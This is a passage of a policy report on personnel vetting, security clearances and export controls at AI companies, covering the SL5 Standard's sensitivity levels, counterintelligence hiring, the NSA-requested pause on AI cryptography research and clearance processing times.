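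An AI project could follow the same pattern. If an agency wanted to test a company's model against a real foreign hacking campaign, one compartment might hold the intelligence about the hackers and another might hold the test questions based on it. The engineers who run the tests would need only the questions. A few people would belong to both compartments to make sure the questions still matched the intelligence.

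Compartments limit how much a leaker can reveal. If a project needs 500 people, officials could split them into 25 compartments of 20, with nobody in more than one. On the assumptions used earlier, there is still a 39 percent chance that someone leaks during the year, but only a 2 percent chance for any particular secret. Few real projects divide this neatly, because managers and system administrators tend to need access to several compartments. Their leaks would also do the most damage.

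Access lists grow unless someone removes names from them. Executive Order 12968 requires agencies to end a person's access when the need for it ends, and that decision is final. For special access programs, security staff also debrief anyone who is away for more than 180 days, unless the person still needs access at the new location. People who remain in a program must confirm or update their questionnaire answers every year. If a contractor's employee moves to a different contract, her access does not automatically transfer.

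People who leave a program still remember its secrets. If a program has 20 places and replaces everyone each year, 100 people know its secrets by the fifth year, and the illustrative risk of a leak that year is about 10 percent, rather than 2 percent if the same 20 people had stayed. One-time read-ons have the same drawback, since each new expert is one more person who knows something. An agency should therefore bring back the same engineer where it can, and give her a regular place on the access list if it needs her often enough.

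Even a small cleared group can include someone who leaks. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a large collection of NSA files in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency also monitored its own staff extensively for unusual behavior. These measures make it harder for one insider to copy files, but they cannot stop insiders from describing what they remember.

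### Sharing the result and keeping the secret

A company can sometimes benefit from classified information without any of its employees seeing the classified version. The agency that holds the information removes whatever would reveal its sources and methods and passes on the rest, a process officials call sanitizing.

While the FBI was briefing bankers on who was behind the bank attacks of 2012 and 2013, the bureau and the Department of Homeland Security also notified 129 other countries about 130,000 internet addresses the attackers had used. Many belonged to ordinary computers that the attackers had infected, and FBI officials said the notices helped other countries clean some of them. A network engineer can block an address without knowing who controls it, so the addresses could help many defenders who had never attended a classified briefing.

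A threat warning to an AI company could work the same way. An agency might list the malicious software to look for or the equipment to replace, and leave out how it found the threat. The company's security team could act on the list at once. But even a sanitized warning can end up alerting the hackers. If the company suddenly replaces every switch of one type, they may realize that someone has discovered their method.

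An agency could also put its knowledge into a tool. Suppose government weapons scientists helped a company build a filter to stop its model from answering dangerous nuclear questions. The scientists could use classified knowledge to decide which requests the filter should block, and the company could run it without learning the reasons. The scientists would first have to make sure that the filter itself did not contain classified weapons data. They would also have to consider what a user could learn by sending it thousands of slightly different questions and noting which ones it blocked.

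Government staff could run a company's model against classified questions and report only the score, perhaps with a general description of the weak areas. That may be enough for the company to decide whether to delay a release. It is less helpful to the engineers who have to fix the model, because they cannot see which answers were wrong.

The company's engineers would face the same problem whenever the nuclear filter blocked a physics student's harmless question, because they could not tell whether the block was a mistake or was justified by information they were not allowed to see. They would have to send the case back to the government scientists or ask a cleared colleague. One or two such colleagues might be enough for a filter that rarely makes mistakes, but a system that needs daily repairs would require more.

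## The case for vetting staff without a clearance

Most people at an AI company never handle anything classified. A foreign spy would most like to steal the weights of an unreleased model or the method used to train it. Both belong to the company, and a researcher can access them without a clearance. Supporters of vetting therefore want AI companies to screen their own staff, with stricter checks for those who could do more damage.

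Under the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal guide to personnel vetting, agencies already decide how closely to check someone by estimating how much damage a person in that position could cause. An AI company could do the same without waiting for a sponsor or a contract, and it could include staff who are not US citizens.

### Five sensitivity levels

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), of the SL5 Task Force, set out a detailed plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force is a nonprofit group that worked with security staff from AI companies and government specialists. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The plan is designed around an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, according to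 the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard is a preliminary draft meant to help companies reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

The company gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most dangerous models and to critical security systems. In a forum comment, Luis Cosio, who helped write the standard, compared this to a practical clearance system for AI assets. The company also labels its weights, training data, test sets and other assets by sensitivity. The label determines who can access an asset, what the company logs and whether two people must approve an action.

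The standard describes access only for the lowest and highest levels. It leaves the boundaries of the middle three to a separate framework document but sets out how the obligations increase.

| Level | Access | What the employee agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits; rescreening every 18 months |
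| SenL-2 | Defined in the framework | Same as SenL-1 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Defined in the framework | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | Disclosure form and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Defined in the framework | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges two-person approval | Adds interviews with the employee and references |
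| SenL-5 | Custody of model weights | Also follows custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | Interviews and intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months |

Even at SenL-1, every employee completes a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's long clearance questionnaire. The company may check the answers only against sources a private employer can lawfully use. The questionnaire is a lot to ask of a receptionist, and it fits poorly with proportionate vetting. The rescreening intervals also differ by only five months between the lowest and highest levels. The levels differ more in interviews, monitoring and what people may do alone.

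Two-person approval matters most at the highest level because it still works if the vetting has missed a spy. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Custodians may enter the secure Red Zone without an escort, but two authorized people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a custodian to escort them.

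Two custodians could still conspire. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose security controls the standard builds on, suggests rotating approval duties to make this harder. Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

### From the finance office to the model weights

Suppose a company adopts the standard and hires a data analyst for its finance office, a SenL-1 job. He completes the disclosure form, signs a nondisclosure agreement and accepts that the company will audit his accounts. He cannot enter the Red Zone unless a custodian escorts him.

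Two years later he joins a team that tests whether new models can hack into computer networks. The company rates this job SenL-3, so it screens him again and he signs a stricter agreement. If he is still in touch with a university friend in Moscow, he now has to report it. He also needs to check whether his weekend consulting is still allowed.

He then moves to the team that maintains the storage for the model weights, at SenL-4. Investigators interview him and people who know him, and he must tell the company before he travels. If the team needs him before the checks are complete, the company can give him provisional access with extra safeguards.

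After another promotion, he becomes a custodian at SenL-5. He has to copy a model from one secure system to another. The file exceeds the limit on outgoing data, so he must move it on an encrypted drive, and a second authorized person must approve the transfer. If monitoring shows him opening systems unrelated to the job, the company can suspend his access. Some restrictions will still apply to him after he resigns.

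He still has no right to see classified information. If US intelligence learned that a foreign service was trying to steal the model he looks after, his SenL-5 status would not get him into a classified briefing. The company would need a sponsor to put him through the clearance process, and the government would do its own investigation. This can be easy to miss because the standard calls SenL-5 a "clearance" and bases the Red Zone on government rules for SCIFs. But the company's own security chief certifies the Red Zone, and that certification does not allow classified material to be kept there.

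### Foreign staff and export controls

Export law can cover unclassified information. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country of nationality. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can see technology that her Chinese colleague on a work visa cannot see without a license.

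Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have dealt with this rule for decades, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. They write technology control plans, which set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

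AI makes such a plan harder to write because a model can generate controlled information on demand, whereas a company in another industry can record who opened which file. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon might receive controlled technical data in the answer, even if the model itself is not controlled. The article therefore recommends logging employees' questions and the model's replies.

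The question of who may use the models became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department briefly required a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. The article argues for judging foreign employees mainly by their contacts and conduct, with deeper checks for greater access:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of screening lists.
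- People who query unreleased models or run weapons or hacking tests would also undergo a review of their ties to certain countries. It would cover regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial links.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company could judge them by an adapted version of the government's clearance guidelines.

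The review of foreign ties comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military technology. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The section mainly concerns foreign companies that receive American military technology, so a US company can adopt the same review but cannot use it to avoid needing a license.

Recent cases support looking beyond nationality. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, describes threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may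 be counterintelligence*, 2026). A company that focused only on Chinese nationals could easily miss such a case.

But good vetting does not remove the need for a license. Some exceptions let companies share controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

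Military technology is harder still, because the government's policy under ITAR is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A company cannot always predict which set of rules will cover a model's answer. Just Security accepts that companies may have to exclude some employees from certain weapons tests, whatever their personal records, so nationality would still decide some cases.

### What a company cannot find out

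Standard commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, as Gekker and colleagues point out. A government investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. A company can ask about many of these on a form, but it has fewer ways to check the answers and cannot search intelligence files.

An ordinary background check may not reveal that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone close to an employee. Intelligence agencies may have evidence of the recruitment, such as surveillance records, that an employer cannot obtain. Vetting that draws on this evidence could identify risks among staff who do not hold a clearance.

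The case also shows how hard it is to vet the person in charge. Under proportionate vetting, a chief executive with wide access should face some of the strictest checks, but the people who carry them out work for the chief executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen.

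Better information would help, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the insider threat, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

State law limits how companies can use the information they do have. Many leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate. The employer must tell the candidate in writing about the nature and scope of the inquiry and get the candidate's written permission. The candidate also has the right to request a copy of the report.

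These rules help an honest candidate correct a mistake, but a spy could also use them to learn what investigators have found. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments. A company could do more of the checking itself, though California also gives candidates some rights over public records that an employer collects directly.

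Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether companies could carry out all the monitoring they propose under California's privacy laws or Illinois's law on biometric data. They also leave open how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. This is a serious gap, because one of the main attractions of company vetting is that it can include non-citizens.

### Companies' own counterintelligence teams

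AI companies are hiring specialists to do some of this work. Ma gives figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, for people hired into counterintelligence roles:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The hiring figures do not show how large each team is now. The category can also include people who track foreign hackers, so it is unclear how many of the new staff vet colleagues.

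In 2024, OpenAI advertised for someone to investigate threats to company secrets, asking for three years' experience and offering $140,000 to $275,000, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A senior version of the job now requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, with a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. Even a team focused on company secrets may therefore need some cleared members.

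*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation into these defenses. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, but it is hard to judge from this general description how well they work.

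These recruits may know how foreign services approach employees and how to question a candidate about a gap in a résumé, but they cannot bring the government's files with them. Anthropic also warned investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expects more to do so. A skilled interviewer may catch some of them, but government identity and intelligence records could expose others more quickly.

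### Proposed remedies and their costs

Just Security suggests that the government could vet candidates and tell the company only whether it recommends giving them access. The government would keep the sensitive findings, so the company would hold no counterintelligence report that it might have to disclose. Congress could also override California's disclosure procedures and similar rules in other states for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

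The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working draft, sets out two routes for the highest levels. The first is a formal partnership in which the government would investigate employees and judge the results. The task force considers this the strongest option, but it may require new legal authority. The second is the company-run SenL system, which can work without the government but would benefit greatly from government information.

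Greater sharing has clear drawbacks for privacy. Suppose an agency confuses a candidate with someone of the same name and advises the company not to give her access. If an outside firm had made that mistake, California's current rules would let her request a copy of its report and point out the error. But if the company received only a one-line recommendation from the government, she might never learn why she lost the job. Someone who is refused a clearance can at least ask for a hearing.

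The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association, wants the government to share more personnel security information with its industry partners while respecting employees' privacy and due process (INSA 2020). For AI companies, that should probably mean letting candidates appeal to an official who can see the evidence against them.

A test based on foreign contacts can also discriminate indirectly. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and calls her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If the company refused access because of such contact, it could exclude many Chinese-born staff, including US citizens, without asking about nationality.

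Title VII of the Civil Rights Act generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It makes an exception for jobs subject to federal security programs, but a company's own vetting rules would probably not qualify. A company could reduce the unfairness by treating ordinary family contact as a reason to ask questions, and by giving more weight to conduct such as hiding a payment from a foreign official. People with relatives abroad would still face most of those questions.

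Monitoring can also affect dissent, because a system that detects an employee sending secrets to a spy could detect one raising safety concerns with an outsider. 虎嗅网 lists OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after a leak investigation among the events behind the recent hiring. Employees therefore have reason to want a safe way to report concerns and limits on what a counterintelligence team may investigate.

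### Government help under NSPM-11

Federal agencies could supply some of the missing information through the partnerships the White House ordered in NSPM-11. Section 4(c) of the memorandum gave agencies 120 days to form these partnerships, but "assisting with personnel vetting" is only one of six kinds of help that the partnerships "may" include. Agencies could therefore comply without helping to vet anyone, and Crowell & Moring describes the effort as voluntary.

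The memorandum does not specify which employees agencies might help vet, which records they would search or what they would tell the employer. It also requires agencies to act within existing law and available funding. If an agency needs new authority to investigate private employees who have no clearance, Congress will have to provide it.

President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, so the deadline was October 3, 2026. It is unclear whether any agency had helped an AI company vet its staff by then. There are signs of broader cooperation against foreign spies, though this need not include checks on individual employees. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, though some executives call the help one-sided. In December, DiMolfetta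 (2026) reported on further cooperation in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

Other federal support has shrunk. According to IANS, the Trump administration disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments had created to fight technology theft.

Agencies might also keep any help with vetting private. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks but did not plan to publish the details. Agencies would have at least as much reason to keep quiet about checks on named employees, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that none have taken place.

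## The case for requiring clearance for the most sensitive AI research, and the case against

A company that vets its own staff decides who works on its research. In late 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly considering rules that would give the government part of that decision. Under these rules, AI company employees would need a government clearance for some work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret, even if the company had started the work itself and used no government information.

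An ordinary clearance requirement protects the government's secrets. Suppose a mathematician at an AI company wants to read an NSA report on code-breaking and the government refuses her a clearance. She cannot read the report, but she can keep using her employer's model to look for weaknesses in an encryption algorithm. If the research itself required a clearance, the same refusal would end her project, and she might also lose access to results she had already found.

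The existing clearance system does not suit this second kind of rule. A sponsor must show that someone needs classified information, but a company's own mathematics is normally unclassified. The government would have to put the research under a classified contract, find a legal basis for classifying it, or require clearance for unclassified work as a test of trustworthiness. The last option would be a large change, because Executive Order 12968 ties eligibility to a need for access.

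### From published attacks to a pause

AI companies were still publishing research on code-breaking in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

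*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

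In a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Anthropic also published papers at the end of November on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new encryption standards, so its pause may have covered only some topics or only new work.

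The government made the discoveries public on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two seemingly conflicting official statements from that day. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information in its own notice, but said jointly with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the attacks still need more work or a great deal of computing power. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to TNW's *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their AI found the flaws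 behind NSA warning* (2026).

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported them and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and did not mention a pause.

### The three proposals

Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was weighing three restrictions:

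- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial AI users would face limits on their ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

Anthropic and OpenAI already do something close to the second and third. They told the government about their findings and say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The clearance requirement would change current practice much more than either of those measures.

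The NSA had shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the government meant them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply, or how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement. The word "sensitive" could cover only attacks on algorithms in use, or almost any serious work on AI and cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, noted that the news site TNW had not independently verified the Reuters report.

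The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that foreign services are targeting the companies' "models, research, and people". Neither article quotes the NSA on clearances, and DiMolfetta reported that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The NSA has therefore denied slowing technology in general, but has not specifically denied the pauses or the proposals.

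### Why the government might want control

Flaws in cryptography take much longer to repair than most software bugs. A company can often fix a bug with one update, but replacing an encryption algorithm requires changing every program and device that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organizations will probably take longer. The NSA has warned that adversaries are preparing to decrypt protected information once they have the means, and replacing the algorithm will not protect data they have already copied.

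This is a good reason to keep the methods secret but a weaker reason to require clearances, because Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to the findings. A clearance rule would help only if it prevented a leak or theft that the companies' own measures would not have stopped.

Requiring clearances might help prevent theft of the most sensitive AI research in some cases. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, and VandeHei points out that the companies secure and police themselves. Continuous vetting and the government's intelligence files would make it harder for a foreign service to recruit someone on the team unnoticed. But no public report describes a theft of the cryptography findings, and clearing staff does not stop a foreign service from breaking into a company's servers, which it could do without recruiting anyone.

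Deciding who needs a clearance would also be difficult. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so someone else with access to the same model might find them by giving it the same task. Clearing ten cryptographers would achieve little if 2,000 engineers could use the model freely. The company would have to clear a much larger group or make the model refuse such tasks for anyone without a clearance. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their internal models as well as their commercial ones, and those safeguards would be useful with or without clearances.

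Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", but he did not endorse clearances in the remarks Reuters quoted. The day before the podcast aired, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

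If the alternative is an indefinite pause, a clearance rule might let cleared staff resume some of the research that the companies have stopped, though it would still be a severe restriction compared with the position before October. It is not known whether the NSA would lift the pauses in return for clearances.

### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

Industry leaders and independent experts argue that research controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not.

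Recent events give this argument some support. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although their statement does not say whether they found the same ones. One source told Reuters that some estimates put China's AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If an American company made a discovery on October 1 and a Chinese company repeated it 90 days later, the secret would last until December 30, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own cryptography.

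The October date is invented, because the companies are withholding their timelines, and the 90-day estimate concerns AI models in general. A Chinese company might lack the right specialists or enough computing power, or it might already be ahead in this field. Three months of secrecy would still help an organization that is replacing its most important systems. But the December 2 warning probably shortened whatever lead the Americans had, because foreign researchers learned from it that there was something to find.

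Anthropic has lost nearly two months of research to the pause, according to one of the sources. If staff had to wait for clearances before restarting, the delay would grow.

### Losing the people who check the results

American AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world. Under the reported rules, the companies would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict key research to American staff. One source told Reuters that the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to look at it.

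The companies' loss of talent is hard to estimate because they have not published how many people do this research or how many of them are foreign. The loss would matter even though AI models now do some of the work, because the companies still need experts to check the models' results.

In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains why some attacks are harder to check than others. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is a subtler improvement in speed and much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but an expert may still need to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. With too few experts, a company could end up with many possible attacks and no quick way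 to tell which ones work.

### Secrecy and repair

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on the search for flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank.

The attack on HAWK is a good example of what open research can do. Anthropic published it while experts were still considering the scheme as a standard, before production systems depended on it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing and adopting new algorithms.

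The same reasoning applies to lattice cryptography. The government is urging organizations to adopt standards based partly on lattices, and Castro says Anthropic's research has raised questions about the safety margins of certain lattice-based approaches. If one of the new standards has a serious flaw, researchers need to find it before everyone has switched. A pause or clearance rule that slowed testing of the new standards could do more damage than one that covered only attacks on the old algorithms.

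The government warned people in December even though the methods were kept secret. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected and followed it with specific guidance. An organization can adopt the new standards without knowing exactly how the old algorithms fail, but deciding which systems to replace first is harder because the government and the companies have not named the affected algorithms.

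Giving the NSA a first look would also create a conflict of interest. The agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it might want to keep a useful flaw secret. Castro recalls the 2013 leaks, which revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency later withdrew the algorithm. The December warning suggests the NSA put defense first this time, although outsiders cannot know about flaws it has not disclosed.

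### Nuclear secrets and earlier disputes over cryptography

US law already restricts one kind of private research in much the way the NSA reportedly has in mind. Under the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. So is information about producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home, with no help from the government, would have created Restricted Data. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it.

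The courts have never settled how far this power extends. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had relied on unclassified sources. About six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The law had delayed the article but had not stopped other people from working out much the same thing.

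Congress never passed an equivalent law for cryptography, so officials have relied on weaker powers. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing some cryptography research might violate arms export rules. The following year, the government used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. After protests, it withdrew the order within months.

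The NSA then tried cooperation, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The pauses of 2026 resemble that arrangement because the companies reportedly stopped work at the NSA's request, and no public legal order required it. But a few companies can halt much more research today than individual professors could then.

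In the 1990s the main dispute was over the spread of strong encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold so they could read messages when authorized. The plan relied on a voluntary federal standard and the government's power as a customer. According to Castro, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system, and the administration eventually abandoned it.

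Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the US government because its export rules required a license to publish his encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the restriction violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the court never issued a new decision. Opponents of a clearance rule therefore have a strong argument from the case but no binding precedent from that court.

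Some of these powers could affect an AI company today, but none clearly allows the government to require clearances for code-breaking research that a company started and paid for itself.

| Authority | Reach over a company's own code-breaking research |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | None, unless the work also produces nuclear information that the law covers |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Can keep an invention secret if the company applies for a patent, but does not make its staff get clearances |
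| Export controls | Can require licenses to share some unpublished technology with foreign persons, but cannot make an American get a clearance |
| Executive Order 13526 | Applies if the government owns or controls the information, or if the company produces it for the government |
| Government contract | Can require clearances for classified work if the company agrees |

A contract would probably be the quickest way to impose a clearance requirement. The government could pay for the research, classify the results and require clearances in the usual way. A company that wanted to keep selling to the military might find it hard to refuse. But a contract would not bind companies that declined it, or university researchers using an openly available model.

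Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require clearance for everyone doing the most sensitive AI research, and researchers would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. A ban on discussing mathematics would be harder to defend in court than a rule about who may use a particular unreleased model.

Congress could also require a government check short of a clearance. Since 2002, federal law has required scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens, including those at private laboratories, to pass an FBI security check. The check is much shallower than a clearance investigation, but it does not exclude most foreign scientists. A similar law for AI code-breaking would let the government screen for some known risks while letting companies keep more of the people who can tell whether an attack works.

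## Can clearances be made fast enough?

A rule requiring clearances for sensitive AI research would hold up that research until the government had cleared the researchers. In September 2026, DCSA told an advisory committee that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average, or about eight months. An initial Secret clearance took 197 days. ClearanceJobs published the breakdown by stage:

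| Stage | Top Secret | Goal for Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 5 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 45 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 15 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 75 days | 197 days |

The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting across the government, gives the overall goal and the goal for investigations in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones's guide for employers on a job board's website, lists the goals for the other two stages. The three stage goals add up to 65 days, which leaves ten days of the overall goal unexplained. For a Secret clearance, the council's goals are 15 days for the investigation and 40 days in all.

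### The queue for a decision

Adjudication of Top Secret clearances takes more than eight times as long as its goal. At both levels, adjudication takes longer than the investigation, which is surprising because investigators have to find and interview people, while adjudicators mostly read files.

The backlog moved to the adjudicators when DCSA sped up its investigations. Slides from NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee on industrial security, show that contractors' Top Secret cases awaiting investigation fell from 12,300 to 4,900 between the end of September 2025 and February 21, 2026, while those awaiting adjudication rose from 1,600 to 3,000. At the Secret level, the investigation queue shrank by only about 3,000 cases while the adjudication queue grew by about 4,900, so the total backlog grew.

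In March a DCSA official told the committee that adjudicators were quickly closing new cases that raised no issues, and predicted much shorter times by the next quarter. Six months later, adjudication of a Top Secret case still averaged 126 days. Working through the backlog may have raised that average, because a case that has waited for months is counted only when someone decides it.

The Department of Energy decides cases faster. It told NISPPAC that Top Secret cases for its contractors took about 4 days to initiate, 108 to investigate and 29 to adjudicate in the last three months of 2025. Those figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and the department decided only about 2,700 initial Top Secret cases that quarter. Even so, a typical Energy contractor waited about as long for an investigation as other contractors did in 2026, then got a decision in about a month.

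### Why other official figures look better

A reader of the government's own reports could easily conclude that a Top Secret clearance takes 57 days. The Performance Accountability Council announced in its report for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March) that investigations were the fastest in over a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret-level cases and 44 for Secret-level ones. These figures measure something much narrower than the 243 days:

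| Figure | Top Secret | Secret | People covered | Stages | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, as first published | 57 | 44 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| Second quarter, as later restated | 90 | 51 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
| Third quarter, old method | 67 | 49 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | Fastest 90% |
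| Third quarter, new method | 82 | 57 | Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | All |
| First quarter, whole government | 205 | 92 | Federal staff, military and contractors | All | Fastest 90% |
| First quarter, contractors | 227 | 156 | Contractors' staff | All | Fastest 90% |
| Reported in September 2026 | 243 | 197 | Contractors' staff | All | All |

The 57-day figure covers only the investigation. It combines contractors with soldiers and civil servants, including some people in public trust jobs who never see classified information. It also excludes the slowest tenth of cases, a practice that goes back to a standard Congress set in 2004.

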